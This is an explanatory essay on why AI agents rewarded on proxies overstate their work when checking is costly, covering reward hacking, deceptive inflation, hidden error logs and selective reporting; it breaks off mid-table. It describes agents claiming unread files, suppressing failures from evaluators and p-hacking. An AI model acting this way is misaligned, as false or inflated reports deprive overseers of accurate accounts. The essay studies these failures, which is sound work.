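# Why optimising agents overstate their results when checking is costly

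## What does it mean for an agent to overstate its results?

A person, a firm or an AI system overstates a result when its report makes the result look better than the facts available to it support. Overstatement is familiar from company accounts and expense claims, and it also occurs when AI agents report on their work. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

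Suppose a company asks such an agent to review the 100 files of a billing program for security flaws and write a one-page brief. (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, describes two similar tasks of exactly this size, built for a test suite called OverclaimBench.) The agent opens 60 files, finds two flaws and stops. It can then write that it read 60 files and left 40 unread, or that it reviewed the whole program and found two flaws. Claiming a full review takes no more effort than admitting a partial one, and the company cannot tell from the brief which files the agent opened.

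In economics, the company is the *principal*, which wants something done and sets the reward, and the AI system is the *agent*, which does the work and reports on it. The *intended objective* is what the principal wants, whether or not it can be measured. Here, the company wants the serious flaws to be found and reported. It can rarely reward that directly, because the brief doesn't show which flaws the agent missed. So it rewards a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the objective, such as a reviewer's rating of the brief. Machine learning depends on proxies throughout. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence and passing tests as a proxy for working code. When the agent is a model in training, a *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns its output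 into a reward.

The *verification cost*, written c, is what the company must spend to find out whether the brief is true. Repeating the review would cost as much as the job the company wanted to hand over. Checking the agent's tool records costs far less, and the company doesn't need to look up every file. If it picks five of the 100 files at random and checks whether the agent opened them, there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one will be among the 40 unread. However, the records show only that the agent opened a file, not that it read it carefully.

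A company that receives many briefs can also save time through *audit sampling*, which means checking only some reports. The audit rate p is the probability that a given report is checked. At ten minutes per check, checking all of 1,000 briefs takes about 167 hours, while an audit rate of 0.1 takes about 17 hours and leaves about 900 briefs unchecked.

Skipping a check can cause problems of its own. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, paraphrases a user who found out only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting otherwise. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) followed conversations in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes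 the time the user spent between messages.

### From scores to behaviour

Developers shape part of an AI agent's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. In the best-known version, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. A newer version uses programs that check answers automatically. These programs are harder to sway with pleasing responses, but they check a narrower range of things. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward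 to a careful derivation and to a guess with an invented derivation attached.

Training often assigns one score to an entire run. The update then reinforces everything the model did in a high-scoring run, including sentences in the final report that nobody checked against the record of the run. Smyth and colleagues note that this favours false reports only if reports that look successful earn reward even when the work is incomplete.

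The general problem with rewarding a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the British economy would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. By 1973 the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to guide policy, but it still held for narrow money. *Whither Now?* (1997), by Goodhart, attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime itself. Banks competing for market share raised their deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing their loans straight back, which increased the money figures without financing anything. Critics blamed lax policy instead, but the same kind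 of breakdown had happened in most developed countries, almost always in the particular measure that the central bank preferred.

*Goodhart's law*, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), holds that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control what it describes. Goodhart stated it as a joke in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In the file review, the regularity is that confident, complete-sounding briefs tend to come from complete reviews. It may hold well enough until someone starts rewarding briefs for sounding confident and complete.

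*Reward hacking* is earning a high score on the proxy by means that do not serve the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, by the expected proxy reward and by the expected true reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders:

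J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B), while J_true(A) < J_true(B).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

The file review has the same structure. Let the true reward be the number of files the agent read, and the proxy the number it claims in its brief to have read. Agent A reads 60 files and claims 100, while agent B reads 80 and claims 80. A scores higher on the proxy, but the company would rather have hired B. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing the proxy carefully cannot fully remove this possibility. Over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards rules it out only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance.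 The proof shows what could happen, but how often training produces a policy like A's is an empirical question.

### Which reports count

Reward hacking is broader than overstatement. An agent that rewrites a test so that broken code passes has hacked its reward even if it discloses the change. Overstatement concerns the agent's account of its work, which can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how good the work is.

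Suppose an agent is asked to read 100 files. If it reads them all and says so, it has done good work and reported it accurately. If it reads only 60 and reports 60, the work is poor but the report is honest. Such a report is an *admission*, and the company can act on it by having someone read the other 40. The agent overstates its results only if it reads 60 files and reports 100. That explicit false statement is an *overclaim*, meaning a claim of work or success that the agent's own record contradicts.

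Yang and colleagues observe that an agent can do good work and still report it unsoundly. For example, it may repair a fault but cite a test it never ran, which overstates the evidence for the repair. A false report is not always an overstatement, however. If a faulty tool returned the wrong contents for 40 of 100 files under the right names, and nothing in the records revealed the error, the agent's claim to have read all 100 would be false but consistent with all the evidence available to it.

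Two better-known failures of language models are similar to overclaiming. *Hallucination* is content that conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, as when the agent opens file 12 and describes a function that the file does not contain. *Sycophancy* is echoing a view that the user has expressed, as when the company remarks that its billing code is secure and the agent agrees. We identify an overclaim by comparing the report with the agent's own record of its actions, which Smyth and colleagues stress is already in the model's context when it writes. An agent can overclaim without making a mistake about the code or copying a user's opinion. The categories can overlap, however. If the agent invents a flaw in a file it never opened, it hallucinates about the program and also gives a false account of its review.

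Saying that an agent overstated its results does not require a claim about its intent. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, a user's program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had been discarding every block of database commands, each of which began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but it had not established that the edit worked. The transcript does not show whether the model "knew" this, but the user lost the same time either way.

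Intent should also be left out because defining overstatement by motive would exclude many of the cases that cost principals money and would be nearly impossible to apply to the rest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that a model can take actions that reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it internally. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning often does not closely match what it then does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also points out that an agent can neglect whatever goes unmeasured without being malicious.

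Knowing a model's motive still helps predict its behaviour. A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but they behave differently when the two conflict. The approval-seeking model would probably report honestly where it believes the grader rewards honesty and overstate its results where it believes the grader rewards appearing successful.

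### Four links from reward to overstatement

The argument that optimising agents overstate when checking is costly has four links.

1. The report affects the reward. If the company paid the same whatever the brief contained, a false brief would gain the agent nothing.
2. Real work costs the agent more than a claim does. Reading 40 more files takes time and computation, while claiming them takes a sentence. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the difference widens as tasks get harder or more tedious, since completion becomes costlier and the claim stays cheap.
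3. Checking costs the principal something. With free and perfect checks the company would examine every brief and no false one would survive. Rogero expects the opposite in programming, where agents are beginning to outrun the tools that verify their work and checking may become the bottleneck.
4. Optimisation finds the difference. Training moves a model towards whatever earns reward most cheaply, and Wang and colleagues argue that surface features of a good answer are often cheaper to produce than a better answer. Theorists call one form of the result deceptive inflation, in which apparent reward rises together with the evaluator's overestimate.

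Remedies address different parts of the problem. Graders can weaken the connection between report and reward by scoring the tool records instead of the brief, or by rewarding an admission of failure nearly as much as a claim of success. Smaller batches of files make the real work easier. Requiring the brief to quote a line from every file makes a false claim harder to produce, and penalising false claims makes them less rewarding, though a penalty only works if somebody checks. Automatic tests and searchable logs make each check easier, while audit sampling reduces the number of checks. Developers can also restrain the optimisation, for instance with the standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, or by excluding successful hacks from the runs that the update reinforces.

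The chain could still be the wrong explanation for some of what AI agents do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* raises the possibility that some training environments structurally reward apparent success and that the habit carries over into ordinary use, which fits the chain. Smyth and colleagues suggest a similar cause and a rival one, but they tested neither. In the rival account, perhaps the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have separated finishing a task from claiming to finish it, and a model could learn to make the claim without ever being rewarded for a false report. If so, checking more reports during training would catch nothing, because all of them would be true. Developers would have to train on harder tasks before checks could help.

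## Why does optimising a proxy inflate reports as well as degrade work?

An agent rewarded on a score tends to neglect whatever the score doesn't measure. Suppose the company in the file review starts rewarding its agent for each file that the tool records show as opened. This reward gives the agent a reason to open all 100 files, but not to read them carefully. If careful reading takes computation that could go towards opening more files, the agent will read less carefully.

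### Neglect of what the score leaves out

Incentive pay motivates people to work harder, but it also affects which of their duties they neglect. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Factories that pay by the piece face the same worry, because workers may raise volume at the expense of quality or, if someone inspects quality, wear out the shared machines.

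In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides attention among several tasks and is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The burden on the agent depends only on the total amount of work. In one case, a builder remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to the owner. Under a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the owner's wishes. Under any bonus for punctuality, each hour moved from detail to speed earns money, so the builder moves them all. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom give this as a reason why home contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality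 more easily, and their contracts often do include a bonus for finishing on time.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. If doing the rewarded task makes the other one easier, there is more reason to reward it. For example, an agent has to open a file before reading it, so rewarding the agent for opening files may also lead it to read some of them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They divide the quality of a piece of work into N dimensions, of which the evaluation measures only K. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, and each dimension has diminishing returns. The principal gives each dimension a weight w, and the score gives each measured dimension a weight m. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising quality with these *effective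 weights*:

- measured dimension: λm + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the score, rather than the principal's own priorities, drives the agent's behaviour. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

A dimension's *distortion index*, D, is its effective weight divided by the weight the principal gives it. Every unmeasured dimension has D = 1 − λ, and every measured dimension has a higher value. Since the budget is fixed, effort shifts from the unmeasured dimensions to the measured ones.

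Suppose the agent has 100 units of effort to divide between opening files, which the company measures, and reading them closely, which it doesn't. Let quality in each be the square root of the effort spent, and let the company value the two equally, with w = 1 for both. The best split for the company is 50–50, which gives a total quality of 14.1. If m = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for opening and 0.5 for reading. With square roots, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the agent spends 80 units opening files and 20 reading them. Total quality falls to 13.4, a loss of about 5 per cent. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23 per cent.

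Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index D compares with the others, because all the effort comes out of one budget. Wang and Huang state that, when all dimensions have the same production function, a measured dimension gets too much effort if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1. But in the same example, at λ = 0.5, the index for opening files is exactly 1, and opening files gets 80 units instead of 50. If the company lowers m to 0.6, the index drops to 0.8 and opening files still gets about 72 units. Their main result, that unmeasured dimensions lose effort, still holds with this correction. They also accept that the loss is smaller when the same effort improves several dimensions at once.

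### Do more tools make neglect worse without limit?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes search results correctly to a code editor. If a fixed share of pairs interact, the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. Connecting a new tool takes roughly the same effort each time, but checking it against all the earlier tools takes more and more. Evaluation budgets therefore fall behind, and the measured share of quality shrinks towards zero.

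Wang and Huang assume the quadratic growth as one of their axioms. They defend it on the grounds that tools which never interact would offer little advantage in combination. But tools could interact without producing quadratic growth. If each tool interacts with about five others, however many tools there are, the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to the number of tools. An evaluation budget that grows at the same rate would keep up.

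Showing that coverage shrinks is also not enough to show that harm grows. Suppose that a fifth of all pairs interact and that the evaluation measures one dimension per tool, with the same equal weights, square roots and λ = 0.5 as before. The table compares two assumptions about the score. In the first, each measured dimension keeps the weight m = 1. In the second, the score's total weight stays equal to the principal's total weight across all dimensions, so each measured dimension counts for more when the score covers a smaller share of them.

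| Tools | Quality dimensions | Share measured | Value lost if m stays at 1 | Value lost if total weight keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

Under the first assumption, the loss shrinks. Almost all of the work ends up in unmeasured dimensions, which all have the same effect on the score, so the agent divides its effort among them much as the principal would. Under the second, the loss grows because the score's full weight is on the few dimensions it covers. The second assumption may be closer to real training, in which a run gets a score of similar size however little the score covers, but Wang and Huang do not argue for it. They assume that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which their first result does not establish.

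A developer might respond by having one judge score the entire run, interactions included, but the score would have to respond to each dimension of the work. A judge who sees only the brief cannot score how carefully the agent read file 73. Wang and Huang object more broadly that a single score gives feedback on only one dimension. However, the principal's own valuation of the work is also a single number, and an agent rewarded on exactly that number would neglect nothing. The claim about tools could be tested by giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring quality on dimensions that nobody rewards. Wang and Huang suggest this experiment but have not run it.

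### When the report itself raises the score

An agent can neglect its work without overstating what it did. For example, it might skim 100 files and accurately report that it opened them. In the model so far, the score depends on the real quality of the work on the dimensions it covers. Overstatement helps the agent only if the report can raise the score separately from the work.

The model of Wang and Huang contains no separate report, so this step extends it. Let

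score = a × (files opened) + b × (files claimed in the brief).

If b, the weight on files claimed, is zero, a false claim earns nothing. If b is positive and nobody checks, the agent does best to claim all 100 files, however many it opened. Suppose a, the weight on files opened, is 1 and b is also 1. An agent that opens 60 files scores 120 if it reports 60 and 160 if it claims 100. Opening the other 40 would still raise its score to 200. If instead a = 0 and b = 2, the score depends only on the report, and an agent that claims 100 files scores 200 whether it opened 100, 60 or none. Moving all the weight from the work to the report therefore increases the reward for overstating and removes the reward for working. This is why inflated reports and degraded work tend to occur together, although either can occur alone.

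Graders often give weight to the report because it is most of what they see. Wang and colleagues use "survivor features" to mean traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that keep their influence when an evaluator reduces many criteria to one number. Wang and Huang describe human raters who struggle to tell an answer that is "correct but uncomfortable" from one that is wrong but pleasing. A confident claim of a complete review could score well for the same reasons. Selecting and reporting the best of many noisy outcomes can also make results look too good, but this requires no false claim.

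The older economic model of Holmstrom and Milgrom already allows for this, since a performance measure may respond to activities that the principal does not want, such as manipulating accounting figures. If manipulation wastes resources, the principal should weaken the incentive until the extra work it produces balances the waste it causes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her performance rating. She inflated the measure itself rather than neglecting other work, as a teacher would by dropping creative writing to prepare for the test.

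Wang and Huang similarly conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent may gain more by making its output harder to assess than by improving it. They state that they have not proved this.

### Apparent return and true return

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account, covering reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Each run of the agent has a true return, G, which measures how much the run is worth to the evaluator. The evaluator sees an observation of the run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which run produced it. The *apparent return*, G_obs, is the average true return of the possible runs, weighted by that belief.

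The evaluator compares pairs of runs and usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return, more reliably when the difference is large. This assumption is generous, since real evaluators make other mistakes too. Standard training treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns to reward apparent return. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, rather than the highest average true return, J.

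Lang and colleagues then split the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds:

- *Overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which a run looks better than it is. It is zero if the run does not look better.
- *Underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which a run looks worse than it is. It is zero if the run does not look worse.

Both failure modes compare a policy with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs), and the evaluator overrates it more (higher average E⁺). In *overjustification*, the evaluator underrates the policy less (lower average E⁻), but the policy performs worse (lower J). The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work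 would inform the adviser better but leave no time for planning.

Their central theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. Suppose training produces a policy that is optimal under J_obs but not under J. Compared with a policy that is optimal under J but not under J_obs, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so

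E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G.

Averaging over a policy's runs gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the trained policy. This difference equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻, so average E⁺ must have risen or average E⁻ must have fallen. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. The argument applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so training doesn't have to reach a perfect optimum.

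The result matters for agents because their runs are long. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on it to cover cases where evaluators judge a run from a partial view because they lack the time or capacity to assess all of it.

### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that suppresses error messages but still lets a success appear in the log.

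Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth a further 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and if the agent hides the failure, that subtracts another r because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

Suppose the log shows the drivers and then nothing. Either the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the apparent return of this silent log is

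1 − q(5 + r).

A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. Hiding the failure looks better than showing it when 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

q < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent (5/6) sure that a failure occurred when the log mentions none. With r = 20, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that r = 1 and that q is 50 per cent. Installing with normal logging has an average true return of 3.5 and the same apparent return. Installing with suppressed errors has an average true return of 3.0 but an apparent return of 4.5, so training favours it. The 1.5 difference between its apparent and true returns is its average overestimation error.

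With r = 20 and the same 50 per cent suspicion, honest logging is the better choice for the agent. But if suspicion drops to 10 per cent, suppressing errors has an apparent return of 4.75 and a true return of −6.5. A strong dislike of hidden failures does little good if the evaluator rarely suspects one. Because the evaluator in this example never finds out what happened, r affects training only by making every silent log look worse, including the logs of agents that simply stopped.

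A second example from Lang and colleagues combines inflation with neglect. An agent installs Python and is then supposed to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator is 90 per cent confident that a silent log means success. Counting only the return from the NumPy step, skipping the installation has an apparent return of 4.5 and a true return of zero. Attempting it with the default settings has a true return of 2 but an apparent return of only 1.75, because failures show up in the log. Skipping the installation therefore looks better to the evaluator, who assumes from the silent log that it probably succeeded.

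Lang and colleagues trained policies in these small environments with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. They also cite experiments in which training language models with time-limited or partly informed evaluators produced deceptive behaviour.

### Two limits of the theorem

The theorem does not prove that reports will inflate, because a policy can satisfy it through overjustification instead. If the installation in the CUDA example succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and r = 1, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But if the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence hides a failure, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has a true and apparent return of −2.5, which is the highest apparent return of the three options. Training therefore favours an attempt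 that will probably fail, only because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything.

Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion cannot fix this case, because low suspicion leads to hidden failures and high suspicion leads to pointless attempts. Lang and colleagues show that standard training never selects stopping if the chance of success is above zero but below one third. An attempt with suppressed errors either visibly succeeds or produces the same log as stopping, so on average it always looks better than stopping.

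The other limit is more directly relevant to overclaims. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they deliberately exclude agents that tell the evaluator how things went. One example they give is an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely gives assurances that the assets are growing. The written brief in the file review is another such case.

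We can extend the theorem by treating the finished brief as a file in the environment that the evaluator observes. The algebra still holds because it uses only the difference between apparent and true returns. But the extension doesn't cover how an evaluator should interpret a claim from an agent that benefits from being believed, and a sensible evaluator would discount such a claim.

### Does a sceptical reader solve the problem?

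Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in the special case where the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. In the CUDA example with r = 1 and even odds of success, an evaluator who knew that the policy always suppresses errors would recognise every silent log as a failure worth −5. The policy's apparent return would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0, which is less than the 3.5 from honest logging.

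This works only if the evaluator's beliefs keep up with the policy as training changes it. If the agent begins to suppress errors, the evaluator must know at once, without having seen the errors. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. A reader might more plausibly learn how much agents exaggerate in general and correct for that. This reader would be right on average, but two economic models suggest that agents would still inflate their reports.

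*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who care about today's share price as well as long-run earnings. They can raise current earnings by sacrificing good investments that outsiders cannot see, such as extra attention to clients. Investors expect managers to inflate earnings and subtract the expected amount, so they value firms correctly on average. But if one manager stops inflating, investors still subtract the usual amount and undervalue the firm. Managers therefore keep inflating, even though all the firms would do better if none did.

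Stein derives how far this goes. Let i be the discount rate, f the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell soon, and a the weight that investors place on current earnings when they forecast future ones. Managers keep boosting earnings until the last extra dollar today costs the firm

(1 + i)/(1 − f) × (1 + fa/i)

dollars next year. With i = 0.1, f = 0.1 and a = 0.2, this comes to about $1.47, although a dollar today is worth only $1.10 next year. If managers planned to sell no shares, the cost would be $1.10 and they would make no inefficient sacrifice. Stein concludes by rejecting the argument that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

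These managers make the firm look better by damaging its future, but they do not lie, because the extra earnings are real. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models outright misstatement. A sender knows a fact about itself, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and wants a receiver to believe the number is higher. The sender can make any claim, but lying has a cost that rises with the size of the lie. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver adjusts for it and so is not systematically deceived. A sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is, because the receiver would discount the honest claim too.

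A simplified version fits the file review. Suppose agents usually add 20 to the number of files they read, so the company subtracts 20 from every claim. An agent that reads 60 files and claims 80 gets credit for 60. If it honestly claims 60, it gets credit for only 40. Claims also can't exceed 100 files, so agents that read 80, 90 and 100 files all claim 100, and the company can't tell them apart. Kartik finds the same bunching at the highest claims for any finite cost of lying.

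Managers and senders in these models foresee how readers will react. An agent in training doesn't need to, because training updates it by comparing the scores of its runs. Suppose a grader distrusts all briefs and deducts 20 files from each claim. If an agent read 60 files, an honest brief earns credit for 40 and a false claim of 100 earns credit for 80. The gap is 40 files, the same as it would be without the deduction. The company may now have a better idea of what the briefs mean, but training still reinforces the false claim because it scores higher.

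The incentive changes only if something lowers a false brief's score more than a true one's. In Kartik's model, a disincentive to lie does this. It can come from the effort of falsifying evidence, a dislike of lying, or random audits with penalties. As the disincentive becomes very large, claims approach the truth. As it approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated and many different senders make the same ones.

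## Can results be overstated without a false statement?

A penalty for lying has no effect on an agent whose statements are all true. Suppose the company in the file review also wants better settings for a program that scans code for flaws. Its agent tries 100 settings, scores each on a small sample of files, and reports the best setting with its score. Every sentence in the report matches the tool records, but the score is probably higher than the setting would get on a larger sample. The agent has the other 99 scores, which would help a reader see why. A report that leaves them out is an overstatement but not an overclaim.

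### Why the winning score is too high

A score reflects partly quality and partly luck, since some settings happen to suit the sample. The setting with the highest score is probably good, but it was probably lucky too. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the resulting disappointment, which occurs even when each separate estimate is unbiased. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call the same effect *regressional Goodhart*. In their simple model,

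measured score = true value + noise.

Let the true value and the noise be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average setting has a true value of zero. Because the true value and the noise vary equally, on average half of any score is true value and half is noise.

| Settings tried | Average score of the best | Its average true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
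| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The longer search helps the company, since the best of 100 settings is worth more than the best of 10, but it also widens the gap between score and value.

Testing the winner again on new files removes the gap. The noise in the new score had no influence on the choice of winner, so it averages zero, and the second score for the best of 100 averages 1.77. Retesting the winner once adds only 1 per cent to the testing already done on 100 settings. A single new score is noisy, but averaging four of them halves the noise. The company must use the new scores whatever they are, because keeping the better of the old and new scores would bring the bias back.

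The problem is worse when the options hardly differ. In an illustration by Smith and Winkler, three options are all worth zero and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, entirely because of noise. With 100 such options, it would average 2.51. Their 2007 correction changed some of their other simulated figures, but not the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

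Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what was expected beforehand. In the table's example, this means halving every score. *Embedded Agency* therefore describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both can be right, because halving every score corrects the report but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company still picks the same lucky setting. To make this correction, the company also has to know how much the settings really differ and how noisy the test is, and the agent that ran all 100 tests is better placed to know this.

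Normally distributed noise is a mild case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. If large discrepancies are common enough, further optimisation can reduce the true value. Suppose a bug adds 10 points to one score in 100, at random. Testing 100 settings instead of 10 then raises the selected setting's average score from 2.9 to 7.9, but lowers its average true value from 0.99 to 0.77. This happens because the larger search is more likely to include a setting with a faulty score, which is then selected.

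### Many analyses, one report

Researchers can also overstate a result by running many tests and reporting only one. Someone studying a job-training programme can test its effect on many outcomes, for many groups of people and with many statistical controls. Each test is usually summarised by its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. Researchers commonly call a p-value of 0.05 or less significant. If the programme does nothing, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of being significant. The chance that at least one test is significant rises to 64 per cent with 20 independent tests and 95 per cent with 60. A report that presents only the significant test can describe it accurately and still overstate the evidence that the programme works.

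Results can be overstated without anyone planning it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 competing laboratories that never cheat. Ten per cent of the hypotheses they test are true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. More effort reduces a lab's false positives but slows its work. At each step an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs, with small random changes.

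The table shows what the model's formulas imply for new hypotheses when every lab detects 80 per cent of true effects.

| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Publications per step | Published findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A lab that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. In the simulations, effort fell towards the minimum because labs that happened to be less careful left more successors, not because any lab responded to the incentive. Training can affect an AI agent similarly, by reinforcing whatever scored well. A follow-up model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) produced only slightly weaker results when any lab could be copied,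 with a probability proportional to its number of publications.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which labs repeat published studies, on terms that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

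To find out why, they compared fixed groups of careful and careless labs. With enough replication, careful labs could earn more on average, but some careless labs escaped detection by luck and earned the most. New labs in the model copy the top performers, so a chance of being checked that would deter the average lab may not stop carelessness from spreading. The model's formulas suggest another reason. Labs replicate with the same methods they use for new work, so once the false-positive rate reaches 67 per cent, two out of three replications of a false finding confirm it.

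In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues independently rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error in the runs where labs could change how often they replicated studies. In the corrected runs, replication first rises to nearly 100 per cent of studies, because careless replications are quick and always publishable. It declines later, when careless new research becomes more rewarding. Effort still collapses, and the rebuild reproduced the original results for fixed replication rates. However, the model is an illustration, and the original paper did not test a full range of assumptions.

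### Selective reporting by AI agents

AI agents can run hundreds of analyses with little effort. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which were recorded at 6 and 12 months. Four AI agents were given the data and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They could choose the outcome, the sample and the controls, and had to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

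The last three columns cover only the reports whose main finding was significant. A report's opening is its first 800 characters.

| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests stated | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 7% |
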